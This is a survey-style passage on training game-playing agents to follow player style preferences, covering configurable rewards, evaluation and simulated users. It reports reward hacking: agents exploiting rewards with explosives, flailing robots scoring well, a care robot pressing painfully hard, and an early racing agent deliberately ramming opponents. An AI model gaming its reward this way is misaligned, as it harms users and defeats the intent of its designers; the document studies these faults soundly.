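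In interviews, several participants reported that the examples and suggestions had changed or widened their definition. The dialogue was meant to do this, but it makes the accuracy figures harder to interpret. People labelled the test recordings after the dialogue, so the language model may have scored better partly because its suggestions had influenced their definitions. Blair and colleagues didn't train any agents on these rewards.

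### When the words are as vague as the wish

One objection to all these methods is that "clean", "aggressive" and "respectful" are no more precise than the preference they describe. The language model has to fill in the details, and it will tend to choose the usual meanings of such words. A player who wants bold overtaking might ask for aggressive racing and get an agent that rams other cars. The player probably couldn't spot the problem by reading the code, because it would look reasonable.

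Ma and colleagues, among others, reply that users can refine a vague wish once they have an agent to watch, so the first instruction only has to produce something worth reacting to. In a small example, Xie and colleagues told a simulated four-legged robot to lie down. The instruction didn't specify which way up, and the robot ended up on the wrong side. After watching it, the user asked for the other orientation, and the next agent lay down that way. The humanoid's jump developed in a similar way, although nobody had defined a human-like jump beforehand.

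This reply works best for faults that are easy to see and quick to correct. A user can't object to behaviour that the agent hasn't shown, so a rule about wet tracks may stay vague until the agent drives in the rain. In the Gran Turismo system, the user also watched only the agent that the automatic judge had picked, and might have preferred one of the other four. Every misunderstanding also requires another training run. If training time is proportional to run length, each short run in Gran Turismo took about two days, so a user who needed ten corrections would wait nearly three weeks.

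Clearing up some of the ambiguity in a user's description before training would save time. A studio could hold a dialogue like the one in *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (Blair, Larson and Law, 2025) over recordings from existing agents, then have a language model write the reward as code. Blair and colleagues also suggest generating code, but their reason is that consulting a language model throughout training can become too expensive. They expect the code to be less flexible than the language model's own judgement, and they haven't tested combining it with the dialogue.

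## Training many styles and letting the user choose during play

Most of the methods described so far produce an agent that plays in only one way, so changing its style requires another training run. A developer can avoid this by training several styles in advance and letting the user pick. In the most recent systems, the user can switch styles in the middle of a fight.

### Choosing among ready-made agents

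The simplest method is to train a separate agent for each style. *Stack more levels* (2026) does this in Mario games with a runner, a killer that fights enemies and a collector that gathers coins and power-ups. All three earn the same basic reward the first time they reach each segment of a level, plus a bonus for their style.

*MarioMix* (Arzate Cruz and Igarashi, 2021) is a tool that lets game designers combine such agents. The researchers wrote 11 reward functions by hand, covering how fast Mario moves, how he deals with enemies, whether he collects coins and how often he jumps. The tool divides a level into 3, 5 or 10 segments. For each segment, the designer watches clips of two agents and assigns the one that plays as intended. If neither fits, the designer can ask for a similar agent or play the level themselves, and the tool finds the agents whose play is closest. The designer doesn't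 have to wait for training, because all 11 agents are trained beforehand.

Two professional game developers who didn't know machine learning tried MarioMix for 40 to 60 minutes. When asked how closely the result matched what they had imagined, they chose "some resemblance" or "very similar", and neither chose "a perfect match". One wanted Mario to kill a turtle-like enemy and then knock its shell into other enemies. MarioMix couldn't find this behavior because it compares agents by how often they take each action and visit each situation, which doesn't capture a particular sequence of events.

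There were only two testers, and a library of 11 agents limits what a designer can ask for. But assigning styles to parts of a level is a useful idea. Someone playing a racing game could similarly choose a bolder driver for the last lap.

### Making the request an input

Separate agents leave gaps between the styles, and each one needs its own training run. The alternative is a single policy that receives the style request together with the state of the game. Capobianco and colleagues write the reward as

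r(s, a; θ) = r_task(s, a) + θ₁r₁(s, a) + θ₂r₂(s, a) + … + θ_N r_N(s, a)

Each rᵢ is a reward for one style, and θᵢ is the strength of the request for it. A positive θᵢ encourages the style, a negative one discourages it, and zero expresses no preference. During training, the program draws new values of θ at the start of each episode and gives them to the agent, which learns which behavior is rewarded under each request. After training, the user sets θ.

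In the invented racing game, a policy that receives the contact penalty L as an input can learn how much risk to take at each value of L. The user can then set L to 10 for ordinary laps and lower it to 2.5 when the last lap begins.

*Configurable Agent With Reward As Input* (Le Pelletier de Woillemont, Labory and Corruble, 2022) describes a test of an early version of this approach at Ubisoft. The game was a turn-based shooter in which three heroes fight five enemies for up to ten turns. The reward had seven weights, covering events such as stabbing an enemy, taking damage and winning, and the distance between the heroes. The researchers compared one configurable agent with separate agents trained for six styles, over 500 games per style.

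| Style | Wins, separate agent | Wins, configurable agent | Measure of style | Separate agent | Configurable agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knife fighter | 53% | 45% | Stabbings per game | 13.8 | 13.7 |
| Sniper | 77% | 67% | Shots per game | 12.2 | 12.4 |
| Grouped team | 44% | 72% | Distance between heroes | 3.0 | 4.8 |
| Scattered team | 26% | 41% | Distance between heroes | 17.9 | 16.6 |
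| Safe | 61% | 88% | Health lost by heroes | 63% | 50% |
| High damage | 75% | 82% | Health lost by enemies | 93% | 97% |

The separate agent for the grouped style drew 38% of its games. It earned a reward at the end of every turn for keeping its team together, and winning would have ended those rewards. The configurable agent drew only 14%. The researchers attribute this to its also having trained under requests that made winning more valuable, which taught it how to win. But it also kept its team less tightly together, so some of the extra wins may come from following the style less strictly. With the safe style, the configurable agent did better than the separate agent at both winning and following the style.

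Training the configurable agent took 15 hours, while training seven separate agents (one for each of the six styles and one that only tried to win) took 105. The configurable agent also responded sensibly to weights somewhat outside the range it had trained on. An expert still had to choose which events to reward and how far each weight could vary. Someone also had to find the weights that produced a given style, but this was much faster than before because it no longer required retraining.

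### Training for many styles at once

Capobianco and colleagues, at Sony, applied the idea to much more complex games. In Horizon Forbidden West, the heroine, Aloy, fights animal-like machines with a spear, traps and six projectile weapons. The researchers defined 18 style weights: one for melee combat, one for traps, one for each of the six projectile weapons, seven for effects such as burning or freezing the enemy, and three for removing the enemy's parts. The agent gets its information from the game's internal data and operates the controller five times a second. The researchers ruled out button combinations that would be impractical for a casual player.

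Many of these styles conflict, since Aloy can't rely on the spear and the bow at the same time. The program therefore drew requests for each episode as follows:

- In 87% of episodes, it picked one style and drew its weight from the allowed range, with every other weight at zero.
- In 10%, it drew all 18 weights independently.
- In 3%, it set all the weights to zero, which left only the task reward.

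When the researchers drew all the weights independently in every episode, the agent did much worse. It also did worse when the chosen style always had the same weight during training, even though the test used that same weight. Training with both weaker and stronger weights for the chosen style apparently helped. In Gran Turismo 7, which had only a few style weights, the program drew each one independently.

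One recorded experience can also train the agent in several styles. In the invented racing game, a pass with contact is worth 1 − L, which is 0.5 when L is 0.5, −1 when L is 2 and −9 when L is 10. The program can calculate the reward under another request without replaying the pass. In Horizon, the program trained on each sampled step under the original request and four others drawn at random. Without this relabelling, the agent won less often and followed the style less closely in tests against two of the hardest enemies. Adding one extra request helped, but produced fewer wins than adding four. A full training run took about three days on one data-centre graphics processor, with 100 workers collecting experience from the game.

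### Driving styles in Gran Turismo 7

The first racing experiment gave the user control over tyre wear and fuel consumption. At the strongest settings, the agent could drive up to 60% longer before it needed a pit stop, but each lap took two to three seconds longer. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the race. If tyres normally last 10 laps, the agent at its strongest tyre-saving setting could finish a 15-lap race without stopping but would lose 30 to 45 seconds, which helps only if a stop takes longer than that. The user can also choose a setting in between. The researchers tested tyres and fuel separately, with one car on one track. Reversing the sign of the reward weight for tyre wear, so that wear earned a reward, made the agent drift through corners.

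For aggressiveness, the user sets two distances instead of a weight. These are the gaps the agent should leave in front of or behind another car (up to 2 metres) and beside it (up to 1 metre). The reward subtracts any shortfall, so an agent that leaves 0.5 metres when the user asked for 0.75 loses 0.25.

In five-car races, agents with smaller side gaps gained more places when they started at the back and lost fewer when they started in front, but they also had more collisions. The aggressive agent that used Soft-TAC to learn its weights from comparisons hit more cars without finishing higher. Defining aggression by the room left for rivals seems closer to what a player would mean by it, and a distance in metres is easy to understand.

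### Twenty styles in Horizon Forbidden West

The main test covered 20 styles: the 18 above, a default with no style request, and a request to avoid the Skykiller, a powerful weapon that throws explosive spikes. The researchers trained five agents. In each style, every agent fought each of 19 kinds of machine ten times in each of three places, for a total of 57,000 battles.

The style-adherence score ranges from 0 to 1. For most styles, it is the share of its damage that the agent dealt in the requested way. For the part-removal styles, it is the share of the enemy's parts of the requested type that the agent removed.

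| Requested style | Style score | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Default | – | 99.8% |
| Melee | 0.90 | 83% |
| Traps | 0.98 | 92% |
| Each of the six weapons | 0.98 to 1.00 | 88% to 99% |
| Acid, adhesive, fire or frost | 0.84 to 0.85 | 94% to 99% |
| Purgewater (drenching) | 0.73 | 97% |
| Plasma | 0.48 | 94% |
| Shock | 0.41 | 99% |
| Removing canisters, shields or weapons | 0.37 to 0.60 | 94% to 97% |

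The agent followed requests for a weapon almost perfectly. By default it relied mainly on the Skykiller, but it switched to other weapons when asked to avoid that one. The scores for shock and plasma are low partly because the measure counts damage only while the machine is in the requested state, which excludes the damage the agent does while bringing that state about. Even so, the agent did about four times as much damage to stunned machines when asked for shock as it did by default.

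A request also doesn't fully determine how the agent plays. When the researchers asked for an elemental effect, the five agents used different combinations of weapons once the machine was in the requested state. A user who asks for fire could therefore get noticeably different play after the developer retrains the agent.

Stronger requests can make the agent win less often. As the researchers raised the weight on melee, the agent's win rate fell from nearly 100% to 40%. The win rate in the table is much higher, at 83%, even though they measured it at about 95% of the maximum weight, so the two figures probably come from different sets of fights. The user can change the weight to choose how much winning to give up, and sees the result in the next fight.

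Capobianco and colleagues tested whether a single agent for every style plays each one worse than a specialist. They chose five styles with relatively low win rates or style scores and trained specialists for them.

| Style | Style score, shared agent | Style score, specialist | Win rate, shared agent | Win rate, specialist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Melee | 0.90 | 0.92 | 83% | 86% |
| Traps | 0.98 | 0.99 | 92% | 95% |
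| Icestorm Boltblaster | 1.00 | 1.00 | 88% | 91% |
| Shock | 0.41 | 0.56 | 99% | 71% |
| Removing canisters | 0.37 | 0.34 | 96% | 65% |

The specialists did slightly better than the shared agent in the first three styles. The shock specialist followed its style more closely but lost far more fights, and the canister specialist did worse on both measures. The researchers suggest that practising other styles teaches the shared agent things about the game that a specialist never learns. For a studio, replacing many training runs with one is worth the small losses in the first three styles.

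### Switching, new enemies and combined styles

The user can change the request at any time during play, although each request stayed fixed for a whole episode in training. To measure the delay, the researchers switched between the six weapon styles when the enemy's health fell below half. The agent selected the new weapon after 3.5 steps on average, or about 0.7 seconds, and still won nearly every fight. A weapon change is easier to time than a switch to more careful driving would be, because it happens at a clear moment.

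The agent also did well against three types of machine it had never fought, with win rates between 88% and 95% and average style scores between 0.71 and 0.77. One of them, the Dreadwing, flies, which none of the training enemies do. Two strong enemies at once were much harder. The win rate fell from 75% against one Thunderjaw to 23% against two, though the style score fell only from 0.77 to 0.69.

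Users may want two styles at once, such as a particular weapon with a particular effect. Training rarely produced a request for exactly two styles, so the agent had almost no practice at this. The researchers tried all 16 pairings that the game's ammunition allows. The requested weapon or trap did the most damage of its group in 15 of them, and the requested effect did so in 12. Every request that didn't come first came second. If two requests conflict, the agent follows whichever brings the higher return, which may not be the one the user cares about more.

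### When a style reward misses the style

The part-removal styles show how reward hacking can affect some styles of an otherwise successful agent. Machines in Horizon carry canisters, shields and weapons that a player can knock off. The reward counted a part as removed whether the agent detached it or destroyed it, so the agent learned to use the Skykiller's explosives, which often took off several parts at once. Capobianco and colleagues call this strategy crude. The strategy may also explain why the agent tended to remove other types of parts when asked to remove only one.

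The agent removed more than twice as many parts under this style as under other styles, so the style looked successful. The problem didn't show up in the style score because the score also counted the parts removed, not how the agent removed them. A player who wanted careful, precise shots would have noticed it immediately.

The same rewards seem to have caused a second fault. The agent never lost to the Burrower, the weakest machine, but it ran out of time in 57 of 1,140 fights. The researchers think this happened because the reward for parts was high relative to the machine's low health, so the agent kept chasing the machine for a perfect shot when it could have finished the fight.

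The developer has to fix these faults, because every style still needs a hand-written reward. The trap style, for example, combines a reward for trap damage, a penalty for standing near an active trap and a reward for luring the enemy into one. The developer also has to balance each style against the task. The maximum weight was 0.3 for one weapon, the Skykiller, and 30 for another, the Icestorm Boltblaster. The user does none of this work but can choose only from styles that the developer has thought of, and something like "clean racing" is still difficult to express as a formula.

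A developer could learn the style rewards instead of writing formulas for them. *Generating Personas for Games with Multimodal Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2023) uses the same sum of task and style rewards, but learns each style reward from recordings of that style. For each style, a neural network called a discriminator learns to distinguish the recorded play from the agent's. The agent earns more reward the more its play resembles the recordings, and the user's settings determine how much each style counts. The traits that Guan and colleagues learned from ranked clips could also provide style rewards.

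Another option is to adjust a finished agent. Sony AI's *Gran Turismo Sophy™, Five Years On* (2026) describes Residual-MPPI, which adds a planning program to the trained GT Sophy policy. The planner changes the agent's actions to suit an extra preference, such as staying on the course, without changing the policy itself. Residual-MPPI needed as few as 100 laps of data, compared with 80,000 for a method that trains a correction with reinforcement learning. This could help with a preference that nobody included in training, although someone must still express it in a form the planner can use.

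### Asking for an amount

A weight can push the agent toward more or less of a behavior, but it can't set a target amount. If the reward rises with the share of points that come from kills, 50% is always rewarded more than 40%, so a user who wants exactly 40% has to search for a weight that happens to produce it. Two later systems let the user set the amount directly.

In *Automated Play-Testing Through RL Based Human-Like Play-Styles Generation*, Le Pelletier de Woillemont, Labory and Corruble (2022) defined these targets relative to real players. They recorded 30 people playing ten levels of a version of their shooter and used data from 25 of them. A target of 0 for shots means shooting as often as the average player on that level, and −1.96 means shooting as rarely as the 2.5% who shoot least. The agent earns reward for getting closer to its targets and receives a penalty for any distance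 left at the end.

A designer can then ask how a certain kind of player would do on a new level. People won 88% of games on the training levels and 95% on two new ones, while the agent imitating them won 68% and 74%. Though weaker, the agent correctly indicated that the new levels were easier. When it imitated the one group of players who found the new levels harder, it also did worse on them, though that group's results were very uncertain. On the new levels, the agent's overall mix of play styles differed from the players' about as much as the earlier, weight-based agent's did. The researchers warn that in a long game, an agent can reach its targets in ways no player would.

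*UBCL* uses no human data. The user sets a point on six scales from 0 to 1: how much of the map the agent covers, its distance from its teammate, its total score, and the shares of that score from coins, diamonds and kills. If b_t is the agent's behaviour so far on these scales and b* is the target, the reward for a step is

r_t = λ(‖b_{t−1} − b*‖ − ‖b_t − b*‖) / ‖b*‖

The bars stand for distance (or length, for b* alone), and λ sets the size of the reward. Suppose there are only two scales and the target is (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1. The agent starts at (0, 0), so when it reaches (0.6, 0.4), it is 0.4 from the target and has earned 0.6λ in total. Moving away would lose some of that reward. Dividing by the length of b* makes the total reward for reaching any target λ. Otherwise, targets with high values would give more reward, and the agent would mostly learn extreme behaviour.

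The agent was tested in a two-against-two game, where it trained for the equivalent of 5,500 hours of play on a single consumer graphics card. It matched the requested score shares well but moved around the map more than requested. The hardest target to match was the distance from its teammate, because the teammate was following a target of its own. A weight-based agent trained in the same game mostly produced behaviour near the extremes, while the target-based agent also produced behaviour in between.

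The six numbers are easy to calculate from a recorded game, so a user could play a match and ask for an agent with the same statistics. But two players with the same statistics can play very differently. A developer has to choose what to measure, and as with the part-removal styles, the user can't control anything left out. The researchers leave a study with people to future work.

### Whether players have tried it

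Capobianco and colleagues report no evaluation with players either. They scored the Horizon agent by its damage, parts removed and wins, and the racing agent by lap times, places and collisions. These measures are good evidence that an agent meets a request such as "use the bow", which the game can check, but weaker evidence that a player who asked for a more aggressive rival would recognise one or enjoy racing against it.

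GT Sophy's history suggests that such tests matter. According to Sony AI, a week before its first public races in 2021, the agent was crashing into opponents on purpose and blocking aggressively. Testers at Polyphony Digital, the game's developer, warned that this would get it disqualified, and the team had to redesign the reward and train new agents within the week.

GT Sophy has since become a permanent part of Gran Turismo 7. Since March 2025, players have been able to choose its cars and tracks, tune the cars, and set how fast tyres wear and fuel runs out. Sony AI's list of options doesn't include driving style.

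## Judging whether the agent behaves as asked

A high return shows that an agent does well by its reward function, which may differ from what the user wanted. The agent therefore also needs testing against the user's preferences. A sensible test has five steps, and each can reveal a different fault.

1. Measure task success and style adherence separately. A combined score can hide an agent that wins by ignoring the style, or one that keeps to the style and loses more often, as the Horizon agent did at the strongest melee setting.
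2. Watch full episodes. This reveals behaviour that scores well in a way nobody wanted, such as blowing parts off a machine when the player had precise shots in mind.
3. Try situations absent from training, such as a wet track or an unfamiliar teammate. This reveals a style that the agent shows only in familiar conditions.
4. Ask people who did not train the agent. The trainer knows what to look for and may see a style that nobody else would recognise.
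5. Put an agent that received no preference through the same tests. This reveals whether the user's feedback changed anything.

Watching a few episodes can't rule out a rare fault. If an agent rams a rival in a fraction p of its races, a user who watches n races has a (1 − p)ⁿ chance of seeing no ramming. When p is 10%, that chance is 35% for 10 races, and it takes 29 races to bring it below 5%. Few users will watch that many, so it helps to have a program pick out the races with contact.

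An agent's score in Hanabi, a cooperative card game, can drop sharply when it plays with an unfamiliar partner. Siu, Peña and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi*, collected published scores for many agents, out of a maximum of 25. One learned agent averaged 24 when it played with a copy of itself and 3 with unfamiliar agents. Another, Other-Play, averaged 24.1 with copies of itself, 22.5 with unfamiliar agents and 15.8 with people. The scores come from different experiments, so small differences between them mean little, but the drops to 3 and 15.8 are large.

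Testing an agent in one new situation isn't enough either. In *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner*, Yang, Jeong and colleagues (2026) tested cooking-game agents with 12 partners that had their own behaviour preferences and were not used in training. In an open kitchen, their new agent scored 249 and the next best scored 165.5. In another layout, all seven agents averaged between about 18 and 25, with no clear winner.

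Comparing the tailored agent with an untailored one is easy to skip, but it shows how much the user's feedback changed the agent's behavior. Suppose a user asks for clean racing. If the tailored agent finishes 90% of its races without contact and an agent trained on the ordinary reward finishes 88%, the feedback has achieved very little. Both agents need the same amount of training and the same process for selecting saved policies, because that selection made a large difference to collisions in the Gran Turismo 7 experiments.

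### Success at the task, but not as expected

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, released in October 2026 by researchers at Anthropic and the University of Edinburgh, shows how much task success and good behaviour can differ. It used simulated robots rather than video games, so it doesn't show how often game agents have the same problem.

The researchers compared six systems that use a language model to write reward functions, including Eureka and RDA. Five wrote eight reward functions in each of five rounds and trained an agent on every one, while the sixth trained far fewer agents. The 21 tasks came from four collections and ranged from pressing a button to crawling through a tunnel. REvolve, which keeps several separate groups of reward functions and recombines them, did best on three of the collections, and RDA did best on the fourth. Otherwise, no system consistently beat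 the others.

The researchers also tested 30 design choices and found that only four clearly helped:

- keeping the saved policy that scored highest on its own reward function
- summarising the feedback for the language model
- ranking reward functions by success at the task
- showing the language model the last four turns of its work

They then added a handful of simple choices to RDA. The two resulting methods took first and second place overall.

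All these rankings relied on scores that came with the tasks. To see whether a high score meant good behaviour, two of the authors rated 257 clips without knowing which system had produced each one. They rated completion for every clip and naturalness for most. The next table compares their completion ratings with the tasks' scores, both on a scale from 0 to 1. In the last column, 1 means the ratings and scores put the clips in the same order, and 0 means no relation.

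| Collection | Clips | Average score | Average human rating | Agreement on order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-World (robot arm) | 79 | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| MuJoCo (simple robots) | 41 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| Assistax (caring for a patient) | 70 | 0.24 | 0.45 | 0.36 |
| HumanoidBench (walking and crawling) | 67 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.26 |

The two low figures have different causes. In Assistax, the raters were too generous because the arm held a plausible position near the patient, and the video often didn't show whether the tool was touching the right spot. In HumanoidBench, the reward function supplied with the tasks gave scores that were too high. Nine of the 67 learned policies scored above 75% of the function's reference level, but the raters judged all nine unnatural, with the robots flailing instead of walking or crawling.

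To check whether the training program or the reward function was to blame for the strange policies, the researchers wrote two policies by hand. One robot hopped while facing backwards and the other rocked in place. Both earned about as much reward as the learned policies, so the reward function was at fault. In Assistax, a robot that was supposed to scratch a patient's itch scored well on the supplied reward but at one point pressed on the arm with more than 3 kilonewtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms and enough to cause severe pain.

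The raters agreed more on completion (0.83) than on naturalness (0.54), though both raters scored only 24 clips for completion and 17 for naturalness. They were also less consistent with themselves on naturalness. When a clip came up again without warning, the rater gave the same completion score 84% of the time and the same naturalness score 62% of the time. Some of their disagreement may therefore come from each rater's own uncertainty.

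The raters had little trouble agreeing when the behaviour was bizarre. On HumanoidBench, 70 of 73 naturalness ratings were the lowest possible, and the raters were highly confident in all 73. On Assistax, they were highly confident in only 47% of their ratings. Clean racing is probably also hard to judge, because a slightly rough pass looks much like a clean one. A game studio would therefore probably need more raters for style than for task success. The two raters were authors who knew the purpose of the study, and they judged whether the movement was what they expected, not whether it matched a particular user's request.

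An automatic judge needs checking too. In Gran Turismo 7, a vision-language model agreed with people nearly as often as people agreed with each other. The judge in the robot study, Claude Opus 5, was about as accurate as the human raters on poor policies. On the best policies, its ratings differed from the tasks' scores by about 0.42 on average, while people's differed by about 0.23. It also scored clips in which the camera angle hid the important part of the action, which the researchers discovered only by watching the clips. Showing speed, force or contact next to the video would help both human and automatic judges.

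### Putting a number on style

The simplest measures of style, such as the share of damage dealt with a spear, count events that the game records. The result depends on what the developer divides the count by. Suppose a reckless driver hits two cars and retires after one lap, while a steadier driver hits five cars in ten laps. The reckless driver has fewer collisions per race (2 against 5) but more per lap (2 against 0.5).

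*Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence* also covers measures that don't depend on a list of events. A neural network can learn to tell styles apart from recordings, or a program can compare how likely two policies are to choose each action. The dissertation's own approach sorts situations into a limited number of groups and compares what two players do in the same group. In simplified form, the distance between their styles is

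D = w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … + wₙdₙ

Here dᵢ measures how much the players' choices differ in group i, from 0 (identical) to 1 (completely different). The weights wᵢ add up to 1.

The choice of weights can change which drivers look more alike. Suppose there are ten groups of racing situations, and two drivers behave identically in all but one. When side by side with a rival, one always leaves room and the other never does. If all groups count equally, the distance between these drivers is 0.1. If each group counts according to how often it occurs, and the cars are side by side for 2% of the race, the distance is only 0.02. Two other drivers who differ by 0.05 in every group, perhaps because one brakes slightly earlier, have a distance of 0.05 either way. Weighting by frequency therefore makes the first two drivers look more alike than the second two, while equal weighting does the opposite. The dissertation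 tests both kinds of weights on two racing games.

Comparing agents only in the situations they share also fails to detect avoidance. If a user asks the agent to stay out of the swamp and it does, the recordings contain no swamp situations in which to compare it with an ordinary agent. The dissertation develops another measure that goes beyond the situations two players share, which should help detect avoidance.

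Researchers can check a style measure by testing whether it matches recordings to the right player, as the dissertation does with 200 Go players. But the measure may identify players by habits that have nothing to do with the user's request. For example, it could identify drivers very accurately by their gear changes and still be useless for judging whether they race cleanly.

Measures are less informative when they closely resemble the reward, as they did for the part-removal styles in Horizon. At least one measure should therefore be left out of training. For clean racing, the reward might penalise contact, while the test also counts how often rivals have to leave the track.

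### Training a new agent on the learned reward

A learned reward function needs its own test if a studio plans to use it again. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, recommend the following procedure:

1. Train an agent and a reward model together, with comparisons of clips as feedback.
2. Freeze the reward model.
3. Train a new agent on it from scratch.
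4. Check whether the wanted behaviour returns.

If a new agent trained with the same reward model doesn't behave as asked, the reward model may only have guided the original agent through its particular course of training, without capturing what the user wanted. This matters if a studio wants to train another agent after a game update or with a better algorithm, but it may not if the studio will release the original agent and discard the reward model.

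Ibarz and colleagues had seen frozen reward models fail in Atari games. McKinney's team investigated why, using simulated comparisons so they could measure the true reward. In one experiment, a simulated robot called HalfCheetah learned to run. The researchers kept the number of comparisons the same but varied how long the robot trained between rounds of comparisons, so that its total training ranged from 1 million to 8 million steps. With more training, the original agent ran better, but new agents trained on its reward model ran worse.

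The likely reason is that the well-trained agent soon produced mostly clips of good running. The reward model was therefore trained on few examples of how a robot gets from flailing to running, and a new agent has to start by flailing. A racing reward learned almost entirely from clips of competent drivers could have the same weakness. Keeping some early, clumsy clips among the comparisons might help, though the researchers didn't test this.

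Their other experiment used a map with two rooms joined by a narrow doorway, where the agent earned reward for staying in the inner room. The original agents spent most of their time there, so the reward model had little information about the outer room and sometimes gave squares there a high reward by mistake. New agents trained on a single reward model performed inconsistently, and many earned almost no true reward. When the researchers averaged five reward models, every new agent did at least as well as the original.

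Averaging helps because the five models are unlikely to make the same mistake. Suppose the inner room is worth 1, and one model wrongly gives an outer square a value of 3. If the other four give it 0, the average is 0.6, and the agent has no reason to leave the inner room. However, averaging had almost no effect on the original agents, so testing only those agents would not have shown its benefit.

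The length of retraining also matters. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, new agents did nearly as well as possible on repaired rewards in simulations of traffic control, glucose monitoring and a pandemic. But in the glucose simulation, performance got worse when training ran much longer than it had during reward repair. A studio should therefore train the new agent for at least as long as it plans to train the final one.

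McKinney's team could compare agents by their true reward, but a developer has no true reward for a style preference. The new agent would need the same tests of success, style and human judgement as the original.

### What simulated users leave out

Many experiments on preference learning used a simulated user, including the test of PRESCA, in which every label was correct. Simulated users answer immediately and cost almost nothing. Their choices follow a known reward function, so researchers can measure exactly how well the agent satisfies it.

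Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, argued that perfect simulated users are unrealistic and built several with human-like weaknesses:

| Simulated user | How it compares two clips |
|---|---|
| Perfect | Always picks the clip with the higher true reward |
| Noisy | Usually picks that clip, but errs more often when the rewards are close |
| Mistaken | Gives the wrong answer 10% of the time |
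| Short-sighted | Gives more weight to the end of each clip |
| Skipping | Gives no answer if neither clip earns enough reward |
| Undecided | Answers "equally good" if the rewards are close |

The short-sighted user gives each step 10% less weight than the next one, so the first step of a 50-step clip gets less than 1% of the last step's weight.

The two learning methods that Lee's team tested did fairly well when the answers were correct but often poorly with the noisy and mistaken users. Skipping a question or answering "equally good" was more useful than always choosing a clip on harder tasks, such as making a four-legged robot walk. A program that forces a hesitant user to choose may therefore lose useful information.

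These weaknesses still follow simple rules. Cao and colleagues point out that a noisy user errs mainly on close comparisons, while a mistaken user errs as often on easy ones. In *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026) argue that people's errors also depend on what the clips show, since people may, for example, overlook a small but important detail. They simulated several errors of this kind and tested RIME, a method designed to filter out random mistakes. RIME did much worse with these errors than with random ones in some settings, and methods without a filter beat it in most.

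Such errors could be serious for a style preference. If a user sometimes presses the wrong button, correct answers to similar questions will tend to outweigh the mistakes. But if the user never notices light contact because the camera is behind the car, they will always answer as if it doesn't matter. More comparisons would only reinforce this error in the reward model, so a replay from another angle would help more.

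Replacing a simulated user with real people doesn't always change the result much. *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports an average score of 78.6 with simulated answers and 75.5 with human ones over seven robot datasets. The largest drop was from 108.1 to 90.8, for a walking robot. People broadly agree on what success looks like in these tasks, such as opening a door or walking, so the results are weaker evidence about playing styles, which users judge by their own idea of good play.

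A person's answers can also depend on their beliefs about the agent. In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025), participants compared 15 pairs of driving videos. One video in each pair showed faster behaviour that could end in an accident if the driver made an error, and the other showed safer, slower behaviour. Changing participants' beliefs about the agent's abilities significantly changed their choices. Someone judging a racing agent might likewise reject a bold pass because the agent seems too clumsy to repeat it safely, but accept the same pass from a better driver. A simulated user that adds up the rewards in each clip would give the same answer both times.

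Simulated users also don't usually change their minds, whereas some of the people who taught Blair and colleagues' system the meaning of "respectful" did. A method that works for a simulated user with a fixed definition may therefore work poorly for a real person whose definition is still developing.

Asking a few questions again later in the session, as the robot study did with its raters, gives a rough measure of how stable a user's preferences are. If the user gives the same answer to only 80% of the repeated questions, a reward model that matches 80% of the answers may already be about as good as the data allow. If the changed answers all shift in one direction, the user's standard has probably changed, and the later answers should count for more.

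### Whether people like the result

An agent can pass all these tests and still be unpleasant to play with. The best-known example is the study by Siu and colleagues of Hanabi, a card game in which players see their partner's cards but not their own, so they depend on each other's hints. Each of 29 participants played three games with Other-Play, the learned agent, and three with SmartBot, which follows hand-written rules. Participants didn't know which agent was which, and the researchers varied the order of the agents.

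Scores did not differ significantly between the agents, but participants clearly preferred SmartBot. They also trusted it more, understood it better and considered it the better player. Three participants reached 24 points in a game with Other-Play, one short of the maximum, and all three gave the strongest possible preference for SmartBot. One of them had scored 70 points over three games with Other-Play and 35 with SmartBot.

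The 19 participants who considered themselves experienced rated Other-Play much lower than the 10 novices did, while the two groups rated SmartBot about the same. The researchers suggest that experts rely on recognising familiar situations, which is difficult with an unpredictable partner. One participant complained that the agent threw away cards after receiving hints about them. Some participants gave up on working with it and so reported less mental effort. If the questionnaire had asked only about effort, researchers could have wrongly concluded that these frustrated participants found the agent easy to work with.

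This was a small study of two agents, and Other-Play dates from 2020, so the results don't show that people dislike learned teammates in general. In their larger follow-up, Siu and colleagues tried to predict people's preferences from measurements a developer can make before anyone plays with the agent. These could help a studio choose which agents to show players, but they can't replace the players' own ratings.

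In *F.A.C.U.L* (2025), 24 regular players of the commercial shooter Arena Breakout: Infinite compared an AI companion that takes commands in ordinary language with random human teammates, a teammate controlled through a command wheel, and playing alone. They enjoyed playing with the companion and the human teammates most, and thought both helped most with winning. The companion did especially well at carrying out commands accurately, and the command wheel came last on most questions. However, the study only compared these ways of playing, so it doesn't show whether players would notice or enjoy a style tailored to them.

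These studies all concern teammates, and people may want something different from a rival. Predictable moves make a teammate easier to cooperate with but could make a rival dull. However, the designers interviewed by Jacob and colleagues also wanted players to be able to anticipate an enemy's moves. A studio that tailors opponents would need to ask players about challenge and fairness as well as trust.

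Researchers have begun to develop better questionnaires. *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (2026) tests two sets of questions about cooperation with data from 409 people, 94 of whom played Hanabi with a person, a rule-based agent and a learned agent. *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control* (2026) describes a planned study with a question more directly about style. Participants will play a lunar landing game with four agents, identified only by colour, then rate how well their best and worst agents supported their intended style of play, from 1 (got in the way of their intentions) to 10 (understood and supported them). If one of the agents were given no preference, the same question would show whether players noticed the difference tailoring made.
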